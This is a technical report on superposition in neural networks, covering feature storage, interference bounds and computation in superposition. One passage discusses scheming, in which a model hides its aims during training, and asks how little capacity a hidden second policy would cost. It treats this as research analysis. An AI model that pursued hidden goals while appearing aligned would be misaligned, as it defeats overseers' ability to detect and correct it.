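# Superposition in neural networks and the cost of one more rarely active set of features

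## What superposition is and why its cost is disputed

Superposition is the storage of more features in one layer of a neural network than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. When several features are present at once, they can interfere, with each distorting the reading of the others. How much interference one more set of very rare features would add is an open question, and the answer affects what a large language model could store without any visible loss of performance.

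The idea predates today's language models. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces it to work from 2016 and 2018 on word embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent words. In 2020, Olah and colleagues developed it into a general hypothesis about neural networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. Most later work starts from that paper.

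### Layers, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of simple operations on lists of numbers. Each stage is a layer, the numbers it outputs are its activations, and the length of that list is the layer's dimension, or width, written d. To get from one layer to the next, the network multiplies the activations by weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear step. This step is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. After training, the parameters are fixed, but the activations still change with the input.

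A list of d numbers is also an arrow in d-dimensional space, and much of the field assumes that each feature has its own direction in that space. Under this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis surely doesn't hold for everything in a network. Researchers have found the days of the week laid out on a circle, for example. There is also no fully satisfactory definition of a feature, and Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions without committing to any of them.

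Sparsity makes superposition possible. A feature is active on an input if its value there is not zero, and its frequency p is the probability that it is active. Many features in language have a very small p. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

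### Overlap and recovery

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a layer with d dimensions represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. The simplest way to read one feature back is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations with weights taken from the feature's own direction. This sum contains the feature's value plus interference, which is a contribution from every other active feature in proportion to its overlap with the direction being read. An inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its overlap.

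In a wide layer, the overlaps between feature directions can be small even if nobody arranges them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed of synthetic activations, starts from random directions. Their typical overlap shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the layer's width, so it is about 1/64 at a width of 4,096.

Overlap alone does not amount to storage, since a network could pile up directions until nothing was legible. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define superposition by two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

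- the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other (interference), and
- a single decoder, meaning any fixed procedure for turning activations back into feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance (recoverability).

The tolerance is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder may leave unexplained, averaged over the inputs the network receives. A decoder may therefore fail badly on some inputs if those inputs are rare enough. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, but caution that two overlapping features in a layer of a thousand dimensions also satisfy it. From here on, this report uses "superposition" only for cases where the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions.

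Superposition is defined in terms of directions rather than neurons. A neuron is a single hidden unit of a layer that applies a nonlinear step, so its activation is one coordinate of that layer's vector. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 label all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. A short description accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases. Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, but they can arise without it, so the definition does not treat them as proof of superposition.

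A layer with two neurons can represent two features, "French" and "dog", with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes French to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and dog to (−0.71, 0.71). French text now raises both neurons' activations, while a mention of a dog lowers the first and raises the second, so anyone inspecting the neurons individually would call both polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives the exact value of French, unaffected by dog. The rotation loses no information, but it doesn't allow the layer to store more features.

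The same blog post illustrates the difference with a layer 10,000 neurons wide. If the layer represents ten features, some rotation will line them up with ten coordinates, however muddled the neurons look. If it represents a million, no rotation can give each feature its own coordinate. The post's author still expects superposition to cause a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models. That may well be right, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much comes from superposition rather than from rotation or other causes.

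### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out in full the smallest case of superposition, in which a layer of width one stores two features in a single number. The features are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second has the direction −1, so the layer stores the first value minus the second. Applying a ReLU to the stored number reads the first feature, and flipping the number's sign before applying the ReLU reads the second. Four cases are possible, shown here with p = 0.01.

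| Active features | Probability | Stored number | Values read back | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0099 | +1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0099 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

The scheme fails only when both features are active. The two contributions then cancel, and the decoder reports both as absent. This happens with probability p² and spoils two values, so the expected error is 2p², or 0.0002. The alternative without superposition is to store the first feature perfectly and drop the second. Reading the dropped feature as 0 is wrong whenever it is active, at an expected error of p, or 0.01, which is fifty times as much. Sharing is the better choice whenever p is below one half. (A fairer opponent would guess the dropped feature's average value instead of 0. That lowers its error to p(1 −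 p), or 0.0099, and moves the break-even point to one third. For rare features it changes almost nothing.)

Without the ReLU, sharing gains nothing. The best linear readout of the same stored number leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. These two halves add up to p(1 − p), which is exactly the error from dropping one feature and guessing its average. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks with a ReLU, trained on sparse features, often learn this plus-and-minus arrangement.

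The example can be extended to one more feature by giving the first feature frequency p and the new one a different frequency q. Before the new feature is added, the first is the only one in its dimension and its error is zero. Afterwards, its error is the probability that both are active, which is pq if they are independent. If p is one in a hundred and q is one in a million, the error is one in a hundred million. If the new feature is active only on inputs where the first is also active, the error rises to q, which is a hundred times larger but still only one in a million.

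Correlation between features can also make some of the interference useful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text, and found that the networks gave related words overlapping directions. The presence of "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". Overlap can be treated as pure noise when features are rare and unrelated.

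### Nearly free, or taken from a full store

The *nearly-free reading* rests on those tiny products. Interference needs two features to be active together, and a rarely active set is hardly ever active with anything, so a network can add such a set with negligible loss. The textbook-style account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the point that most potential collisions never happen, and names rare features as natural candidates for shared directions. Elhage and colleagues go further, suggesting that a network in superposition noisily simulates a much larger, sparser one, and that superposition may in effect make models "much bigger" than their neuron count implies.

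The *contested-space reading* treats overlap between features as a sign that a layer is short of room. With enough room, training could place every feature at a right angle to every other and avoid interference. When room is short, any added feature must take some from the features already there. SynthSAEBench uses similar language when it describes superposition as forcing features to share representational capacity. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) implies something similar. It distinguishes a weak regime, where the loss comes from features the network leaves out, from a strong regime, where the network represents all the features and the remaining loss comes from their overlap. In both regimes, a wider layer would reduce the loss.

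These readings agree on the mechanism but differ on how much harm added features do. The nearly-free reading relies on an example in which the second feature used a half of the number line that had been empty, and a layer that already holds many thousands of features may have no such empty space. The contested-space reading shows that there is some harm, but not that it is large enough to notice. The amount of harm may also depend on how full the network is. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer effectively carries, weighting each by its share of the total activation, so that a rarely active feature adds little to the count. They then trained image classifiers to withstand adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered to fool the classifier. The estimated number of features rose in networks with ample capacity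 for a simple task and fell in networks whose capacity was strained by a harder one. The estimate depends on a second model fitted to the activations, so it is indirect evidence about the space inside the network.

Part of the interest in this question comes from AI safety, where one concern is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims during training and behaves well in order to pursue them later. Such a model would need a second policy, a way of choosing its actions that stays hidden on nearly every training input. Some arguments against expecting scheming rest on the claim that this policy would use up capacity and so raise the training loss. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters frees the rest for other work, which plausibly improves performance in training. A schemer also has to reason about things that other models can ignore,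 such as whether it is time to act, and that reasoning might need its own parameters. Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that encoding one goal rather than another takes very few extra parameters. A rough calculation puts the difference at no more than 50, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, but leaves out both the extra reasoning and any interference with the model's other features.

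### Dimensions, neurons and parameters

"Capacity" means different things in these arguments. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that go by the name, and much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three resources.

*Dimensions* are the coordinates of an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the most important activation vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Neurons* are the hidden units of the MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear step to each coordinate separately. *Parameters* are the weights that connect the network's parts. A transformer with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions might have 16,384 neurons in an MLP layer, with about 134 million weights into and out of those neurons.

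Saving one resource doesn't necessarily save another. In the one-dimensional example, the second feature needed no new dimension, but it did need one weight to write it into the layer and another to read it out. Similarly, a linear readout of N features from a layer of width d takes N times d weights, even when the width barely has to grow. Computing a new feature, rather than storing one an earlier layer has computed, places further demands on neurons and weights.

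Elhage and colleagues point out that the fundamental constraint is the number of arithmetic operations per input rather than the number of neurons. The two rise together only because most networks evaluate every neuron for every input. A mixture-of-experts model evaluates only a few blocks of neurons for each input, so it can give rare features their own neurons with little extra arithmetic, which might make superposition less worthwhile.

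The number of parameters is fixed before training begins, so a second policy must either take over some weights or share them with the rest of the model. The claim that a rarely active set of features burdens the model "beyond parameter count" therefore needs a separate test for each resource: whether the new features add interference in the residual stream, whether they occupy neurons that other features were using, and whether shared weights serve either purpose less well.

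## Theory: how many features a layer can store

Of these three resources, dimensions have the most developed theory. It describes how wide a layer must be to hold N features if at most k of them are active on any input. The required width depends far more on k than on N, and also on how later layers read the features.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

A layer of d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more at almost right angles. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distribution of the angles between random directions. In two dimensions, every angle is equally likely. As d grows, the angles concentrate around 90 degrees with a spread of about 1/√d radians, and their distribution is already close to a bell curve at d = 5. The overlap between two directions is the cosine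 of the angle between them, so this spread explains the typical overlap of 1/√d mentioned earlier. At d = 12,288, the width used in the examples below, the typical overlap is 0.009.

Even the pair of directions with the largest overlap is close to perpendicular. According to Cai and colleagues' law for extreme angles, the largest overlap among N random directions in d dimensions is a little under 2√(ln N / d), where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten million directions in 12,288 dimensions form about fifty trillion pairs, and the closest pair should be about 86 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.07.

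*Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering, in 1993, that the number of almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Choosing directions at random is enough to achieve this, and the growth rate depends on how much overlap is permitted. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the standard calculation, in which every coordinate of every direction is +1/√d or −1/√d at random. Two such directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2), and summing this over all pairs bounds the chance that any pair exceeds the limit. With 12,288 dimensions and a 1% risk of failure, the calculation allows about two trillion directions with every overlap below 0.1. If the limit is 0.05 instead, it allows only about two hundred, far fewer than the 12,288 exactly perpendicular directions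 available in that space. Exponential growth therefore yields a large number of directions only when the permitted overlap is well above 1/√d.

### The Welch bound

Could a clever arrangement do much better than a random one? On average it can't. Welch proved in 1974 that among N unit-length directions in d dimensions, with N larger than d, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

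*Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) traces the result to the design of signals for communication over several channels, where overlap between signals causes confusion. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, which equals their overlap when they point 120 degrees apart.

Shi and colleagues give a short proof that, for N directions in d dimensions, the largest squared overlap between two different directions is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). The proof puts all the overlaps in an N × N table, with ones on the diagonal for each direction's overlap with itself. The table's eigenvalues add up to N, and at most d of them are nonzero because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least N²/d, the value it takes when all d eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting N for the diagonal leaves at least N(N − d)/d for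 the other N(N − 1) entries. Dividing the first number by the second shows that the average squared overlap is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)), and the largest can't be below the average.

Once N is many times d, the bound is close to 1/√d and barely rises as N grows. Going from one million to two million features in 12,288 dimensions raises it by 0.3%. A crowded layer can therefore store many more features with almost no increase in the unavoidable overlap per pair.

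*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) extends the averaged form of the bound to all linear readouts that respond with strength 1 to their own features. Random directions came within 0.05% of this bound in all seven shapes tested. But meeting the bound doesn't make a set of directions useful. If a layer reuses the same d perpendicular directions for successive batches of features, it meets the bound exactly, yet no decoder can tell which of two features with the same direction is active.

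### How the decoder changes the required width

Small overlaps between pairs of features don't guarantee that the features are readable, because interference from several active features adds up. Garg and colleagues therefore require the decoder to recover every feature to within an error ε, whichever features are active. They assume that each feature has a strength between −1 and 1 and that at most k features are active.

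If the decoder may be nonlinear, a width equal to a constant multiple of k log(N/k) is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. The decoder picks the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activations. With suitable directions, this recovers the features exactly. Specifying which k of N features are active also takes a number of bits of order k log(N/k), or about 1,800 bits for 100 features out of ten million.

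A single network layer can't run a search like that. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, notes that a transformer could carry out such decoding in steps over several layers, but nobody knows how far language models do so. What the next layer can do at once is a linear readout. For this case Garg and colleagues prove that

- a width of order k² log N suffices, and
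- a width of order (k²/log k) · log(N/k) is necessary.

Either way, for a fixed number k of simultaneously active features, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. But the number of dimensions needed now scales roughly with k² instead of k.

The proof that a width of order k² log N suffices uses the nearly orthogonal directions from above. The network writes and reads each feature along the same random direction, and the layer is wide enough to keep every overlap below ε/k. At most k active features then disturb any readout, each by less than ε/k, so the total error stays below ε. By the random-sign calculation, the required width is about 4k² ln N / ε². The factor of k² appears because the width is proportional to 1/μ², where μ = ε/k is the permitted overlap.

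Necessity is harder to prove, because a network may write a feature along one direction and read it with another. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the writing directions of all features are nearly parallel, and so are the reading directions, yet every readout is accurate. Accuracy therefore depends on how strongly each feature's readout responds to the other features, and crowded writing directions alone don't prove that readouts are inaccurate.

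The proof puts these responses in an N × N table, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Alon (2003), such a table must have large rank if all its off-diagonal entries are small. If the layer is too narrow, some pair of features must therefore interfere, meaning that the readout for one responds to the other by more than ε/k. The contradiction requires many such pairs, so the proof applies Alon's theorem to every group of N/(4k + 1) features and finds an interfering pair in each. If a graph links every two features that interfere, then every group of that size contains a link, and by Turán's theorem the graph has at least 2kN links. Some readout must therefore respond too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and an input that activates k of the corresponding features pushes the error past ε.

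Real layers also add a bias and apply a nonlinear step such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds with these additions when features are either present or absent. Adding a bias and applying a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the output is positive exactly when the feature is present, the weighted sum must already have been higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. The ReLU therefore can't separate inputs that the weighted sum has mixed up. In the one-dimensional example in the previous section, the stored number already distinguished the features as long as no more than one was active, and the ReLU only corrected the output values, which lowered the average loss.

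The lower bound for reading values applies only to error tolerances above √5 · k^1.5 / √N, which is 0.71 when k = 100 features are active among N = ten million. The lower bound for present-or-absent features requires only that k be below √N.

### Worst cases and typical inputs

The k² arises because one set of directions must work for every possible combination of active features, including the worst. With ten million random directions in 12,288 dimensions, an adversary could make an absent feature read as half present by activating about a dozen others whose overlaps with it are large and of the same sign. The features active on ordinary inputs aren't chosen this way.

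Vompa fixes the combination of active features first and then draws the directions at random. The overlaps now have mixed signs and largely cancel. If k features each contribute about 1/√d, the total is typically about √(k/d), rather than k/√d without cancellation. A width of 2k ln(2N/δ)/ε² is then enough for a linear readout to get every feature right to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This width grows in proportion to k rather than k². In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) find the same difference in scaling for a readout with a bias and a ReLU. That readout can identify up to order d/log N active features when the combination is random, but with random directions their guarantee for every combination reaches only order √(d/log N).

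The number of false alarms depends steeply on k, the number of features active at once. Suppose a layer with 12,288 dimensions stores ten million features along random directions, and k = 100 of them are active with strength 1. The readout of an absent feature is noise with a standard deviation of √(100/12,288), or about 0.09. If the next layer treats a feature as present whenever its readout exceeds 0.5, the noise must exceed 5.5 standard deviations to cause a false alarm. If the noise follows a bell curve, the probability of this is about 1.5 in 100 million. Across ten million features, that is 0.15 false alarms per input, or about one every seven inputs.

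| Active features (k) | Readout noise | False alarms per input, 10 million features | False alarms per input, 20 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 440 | 890 |
| 400 | 0.18 | 28,000 | 56,000 |

Crowding in a layer depends far more on how many features are active together than on how many are stored. Doubling the number of active features multiplies false alarms by about 3,000, whereas doubling the number of stored features only doubles them. Storing ten million extra features adds as many false alarms as going from 100 active features to 105.

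Simulations give the bell-curve estimate some support. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each of many settings, with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features, and the predicted failure rates got closer to the observed ones as failures became rarer. But the example applies the formula to a much larger layer, and to errors much rarer than 0.25%, the lowest failure rate the trials could measure.

### The marginal cost of a stored feature

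At fixed k, the width required for a linear readout grows with log N. Going from one million to two million features raises ln N from 13.8 to 14.5, so the layer needs to be about 5% wider. With a nonlinear decoder, the required width scales with k log(N/k), so at k = 100 the same doubling requires a 7.5% wider layer.

The cost of a single feature is tiny. In a 12,288-dimensional layer with ten million features, one more would require about 0.00008 of a dimension. By contrast, one more feature that is active on *every* input would require about 123 dimensions under the typical-input formula, and about twice that under the worst-case one. (These figures assume that the required width is proportional to the formulas. The theorems are less precise than that, so the ratio between the two costs is more informative than either number.)

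Holding k fixed is a strong condition. Elhage and colleagues instead hold each feature's frequency fixed, and compressed sensing then limits the number of features to a multiple of the layer's width, with a larger multiple for sparser features. The two results are consistent. The average k is the sum of all the features' frequencies, so if new features are active as often as the old ones, doubling N also doubles k, and the layer has to be about twice as wide. The extra width a feature needs therefore depends mainly on how often it is active.

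Suppose we add a million new features, each active independently on one input in a million, to the ten million in the example. The average input then has one more active feature, and false alarms rise from 0.15 to about 0.19 per input. A trained network can't add width to compensate, so it makes more of these errors.

A hidden policy would more plausibly use features that all become active together. If a hundred new features are active together on one input in a million, the other inputs hardly change. On the rare input, k rises to 200 and there are about 440 false alarms, which adds only 0.0004 to the average per input. If a thousand new features are active together just as rarely, the rare input has 1,100 active features and roughly 470,000 false alarms. That adds 0.47 to the average, three times the original rate. A rarely active set of features therefore adds few false alarms on average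 only if it is also modest in size, or if it replaces other active features instead of adding to them.

### Where the assumptions fail

The example assumes random directions, which training doesn't produce. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released sets of directions. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are second models trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The other 16 were the output weights of MLP layers. Under the best linear readout, all 40 had 0.6% to 20% more interference than random directions of the same shape. They also needed 4 to 40 fewer active features to reach the point where, in the worst case, some feature is certain to be unreadable. The excess interference seems to come from what a model has learned, since it nearly vanished when the autoencoders were trained on a randomly initialised model. If spread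 evenly over all features, a 20% excess would have the same effect as raising k from 100 to 120, which increases the false alarms from 0.15 to about 2. How well such dictionaries match a model's own features is a separate question, discussed later with the measurements of language models.

Vompa's result also holds only if the features' directions don't depend on which features occur together, though the features can occur together in any pattern. In a trained network, the directions do depend on that pattern. This can help, as when "December" supports the reading of "Christmas", or hurt, if features that often occur together interfere with the same third feature. The overlaps then no longer cancel at random, so the estimated cost could be too high or too low.

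The number of active features also varies between inputs. If half the inputs had 50 active features and half had 150, the average k would still be 100, but the average number of false alarms would be about 15 instead of 0.15, nearly all from the inputs with 150. Feature strength varies as well, and a threshold of 0.5 misses any feature whose usual strength is 0.3. Lowering the threshold to catch it causes more false alarms.

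The assumption of exact arithmetic is the least worrying. With unlimited precision, even a single number could encode any amount of information, so a count of features means little without some limit on precision. Shi and colleagues show that a layer can carry at most d times the number of bits in each coordinate. Even one bit per coordinate would give 12,288 bits in the example, compared with the 1,800 needed to specify the active features. Rounding each coordinate to three significant digits would add almost nothing to the readout noise. Other disturbances could matter more. The variance of independent noise adds to that of the interference, so noise as large as the interference would have the same effect as doubling k and would raise the false alarms from 0.15 to 440.

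All of these results take the features as given and concern only whether a layer can store them and a later layer can read them. The limits on computing new features are much tighter.

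## Theory: how many features a network can compute with its parameters

Before a layer can store a feature, an earlier part of the network has to compute it, which takes neurons and weights as well as dimensions. Theorists mostly study one simple computation, the AND of two features. For example, if a layer represents "French" and "dog" as 0 or 1, then "French text about a dog" is 1 only when both are 1. One neuron can compute this by adding the two values, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. A network that uses a separate neuron for each AND can compute only as many new features as it has neurons. Computation in superposition means computing more new features than there are neurons.

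Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limits on how far this can go. If a network must be able to compute any N ANDs that someone might choose, then

- it needs at least order N log N parameters, and
- each layer needs at least order √(N log N) neurons.

A layer of d neurons can therefore compute at most order d²/log d features. That is many more than d, but far fewer than the exponential number it can store. Storing two million features instead of one million takes a layer only about 5% wider, if no more of them are active at once. Computing two million instead of one million takes about 2.1 times as many parameters, or layers about 45% wider.

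### The counting argument

The proof treats the parameters as a message. Suppose one architecture can compute any list of N ANDs, given the right parameters. Alice picks a list, sets the parameters to compute it and sends them to Bob. Bob runs the network on every input and works out which list she picked. Telling M lists apart takes log₂ M bits, so for almost every list the parameters must contain at least that many bits. The argument holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections between neurons, whether or not the network uses superposition.

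Ten million input features form about fifty trillion possible pairs, so naming one pair takes 45.5 bits. A list of N ANDs therefore takes about 45.5 × N bits.

Real networks make mistakes, so Adler and Shavit also let the network answer wrongly on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Here they fix the N pairs, vary only which output carries which AND, and test the network on N inputs that each activate exactly one pair. Bob can still identify Alice's choice if she uses only arrangements that differ on enough of these inputs, as in an error-correcting code. For ten million ANDs, the bound falls from 218 million bits with no errors to 172 million with errors on a tenth of the inputs.

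The choice of test inputs matters a good deal for rare features. On most inputs with two active features, none of the chosen ANDs is active, so a network that always output "nothing active" would nearly always be right and would need no parameters. Adler and Shavit avoid this by testing only inputs on which some AND is active. The number of bits needed to specify the ANDs then doesn't depend on how often those inputs occur, so an AND that is active once in a billion tokens takes as many bits as one that is active in every paragraph. A network can skip a rare feature with little increase in average error, but computing that feature takes no fewer parameters than computing a common one.

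The theorem covers almost every list, but a list with a simple pattern can be an exception because it has a short description. "Combine each of these thousand features with the feature for the current year" takes far fewer bits to specify than a thousand unrelated pairs. A trained model also computes one particular function, not a random member of a family. Adler and Shavit sketch how the argument might extend to language models trained on differently shuffled texts, but they don't prove it.

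### From bits to parameters and neurons

The theorem is about bits. Converting bits to parameters requires assuming that each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, since a single weight with unlimited precision could encode the whole list. Converting parameters to neurons requires assuming that the weights form a fixed number of square matrices. Then d neurons come with order d² weights, so the number of neurons needed grows as the square root of the number of parameters needed. Adding layers can reduce the number of neurons needed per layer, but not the total number of bits.

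A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix has 151 million weights. If every weight used all 16 bits of a common storage format, the matrix could specify at most about 53 million ANDs from ten million input features, or roughly 4,300 per neuron.

The 45.5 bits specify which pairs to combine and which output carries each result. Inside a network the order of the outputs may not matter, since the next layer can adapt to any order. Ignoring the order roughly halves the count, to 24 bits per AND for a list of ten million. If the network may also make errors, Adler and Shavit can prove only a lower bound of order N bits, without the logarithm, which still grows in proportion to the number of features. They acknowledge that their sharper limits may overstate the constraint on such tasks.

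### How neurons can share the work

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly meets their limits. Each AND gets its own small random set of neurons. Both input features feed into every neuron in the set, and each neuron subtracts 1, so the whole set responds only if both inputs are present. Other ANDs share some of these neurons, but rarely many of them, so averaging over the set reduces their interference, and a threshold then removes what remains. Features used in very many ANDs need a different treatment. The construction uses on the order of √N log N neurons and N log² N parameters, and it makes no errors. In later work with Dan Alistarh, Adler and Shavit found the same mechanism in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

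However, the construction assumes that at most two input features are active at once. Allowing k active features multiplies the required network size by about k · 2^k · log N, which is infeasible for k = 100.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, computing the AND of every pair of input features at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. To find the AND of one pair, a later layer averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features. If few features are active, other pairs seldom activate many of those neurons. When the inputs aren't themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of input features.

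This does not break the d²/log d limit, because computing every pair is a single fixed task and leaves the parameters nothing to specify. Parameters are needed when a later layer picks out particular ANDs, because its weights have to encode the choice. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains every pairwise AND in readable form, so a researcher might find a feature in a network's activations that the network never uses. Only the features that later layers act on matter for how much capacity a hidden policy takes up.

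In deep networks, small reading errors in one layer become input errors in the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues put a three-step error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs.

1. It reads every feature, each with a small error.
2. It writes each feature to a random set of neurons, with random signs.
3. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

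Because the features are 0 or 1, the correct totals are whole numbers, and rounding removes any error smaller than a third. If k is small and fixed, a neuron receives errors from about N/√d features. Each error is around 1/√d with a random sign, so they add up to about √(N/√d)/√d, which stays small as long as N is below about d^1.5. A network of width d can therefore reproduce a circuit that handles about d^1.5 features per layer, however many layers the circuit has. At a width of 12,288, that is about 1.4 million features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

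The ignored logarithmic factors can be large. The proof for computing all pairs uses a width that grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For ten million features, that power is about 4.6 billion, before any constant. The error-correction proof also assumes that k is below the cube root of d, which is 23 at a width of 12,288. These results show how requirements grow with N and d, but not how many features an actual model computes. Changes to GPT-2's activations barely affect its output until they reach a certain size, which is weak evidence that real models correct errors.

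One way interference increases the number of parameters a network needs is by making error correction necessary. In this construction, half of the layers only correct errors from the other half.

A hidden policy would be a connected procedure rather than a set of separate ANDs. Apollo Research considered that case in the blog post *Circuits in Superposition*, which packs many small networks into one large one. How many fit depends on their total number of parameters, not on their number of neurons. The follow-up post, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, reports that the original error calculations were wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors grew too fast, and changes the construction to fix this. Its result and Adler and Shavit's both suggest that superposition makes the number of neurons a poor measure of what a network can compute, but that the number of parameters is a fairly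 good one.

### Tiny average error, frequent failure

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, ask how wide a layer that stores features along random directions must be for threshold units to read off the AND of every pair. Each unit adds the readouts of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold, either 1.5 or a better-chosen value. The required width depends heavily on what counts as computing the ANDs successfully. The formulas below apply when N, the number of stored features, is vastly larger than k.

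| Requirement | Width with threshold 1.5 | Width with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The average fraction of wrong outputs is negligible | Much larger than k | Much larger than k |
| A typical input has no wrong output | 8k ln N | 2k ln N |
| The expected number of wrong outputs is negligible | 16k ln N | 4k ln N |
| No input has a wrong output | Order k² ln N | Not derived |

The condition for a negligible average error rate doesn't contain N. Someone could keep adding features without raising the average error rate, because nearly all pairs consist of two inactive features, and those pairs are very easy to get right.

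The average error can be misleading. In one simulation, about 1.1 trillion features share a layer of roughly 270,000 dimensions, with 1,024 active at a time. At least one AND is wrong on 85% of random draws, but the average error is only 7 × 10⁻²² because the expected number of wrong outputs is 427 out of about 6 × 10²³.

In a far larger simulated case, by contrast, all 4,096 draws were free of errors, but the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Many pairs share each feature, so one unlucky readout causes errors in a huge number of ANDs at once. These failures are large enough to dominate the expected count but so rare that none appeared in the 4,096 draws.

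Li and colleagues' formula for a single AND also applies to the layer from the previous section, which has 12,288 dimensions and ten million features, 100 of them active. Reading the stored features caused 0.15 false alarms per input. Reading the AND of every pair with a threshold of 1.5 causes about 46,000 false alarms per input. Raising the threshold to 1.7 reduces the errors to about 70, most of which are ANDs that the layer misses. But no network needs all fifty trillion pairs. For a network that uses ten million pairs chosen at random, even the threshold of 1.5 gives about one false alarm per hundred inputs.

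Whether training penalizes such errors depends on how later layers use the outputs. The failures in the first simulation would barely raise a loss that averages over all outputs. But if a single wrong AND can change the next word, failure on 85% of inputs would make the network's predictions much worse. A small average error among internal features is therefore weak evidence that an added set is harmless.

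Li and colleagues also calculate that the required width grows in proportion to the total number of active features in the layer, including those the ANDs don't use. If the ANDs use only a quarter of the active features, the layer must be four times as wide as it would be without the rest. However, all these widths refer to the stored vector, and each AND still has its own threshold unit with its own weights.

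### Bits per connection

Decades ago, research on associative memory arrived at a similar distinction between the number of items and the amount of information. An associative memory is a network that returns a stored pattern when given a cue. In the version that Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described in 1969, every connection is either on or off. To store a pair of patterns, the network switches on every connection between an active input line and an active output line. At recall, an output line becomes active if its connections from all the active input lines are on.

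A memory with 1,024 input lines and 1,024 output lines has about a million connections. In this example, it is allowed one wrong output line per recall.

| Active lines per pattern | Pairs stored | Bits per output pattern | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 3,200 | 139 | 0.43 |
| 10 | About 7,300 | 78 | 0.54 |

Halving the activity more than doubles the number of patterns the memory can store, but each pattern contains less information, so the total information stored rises only slightly. In this design, the total can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, bits per connection, however large the memory is.

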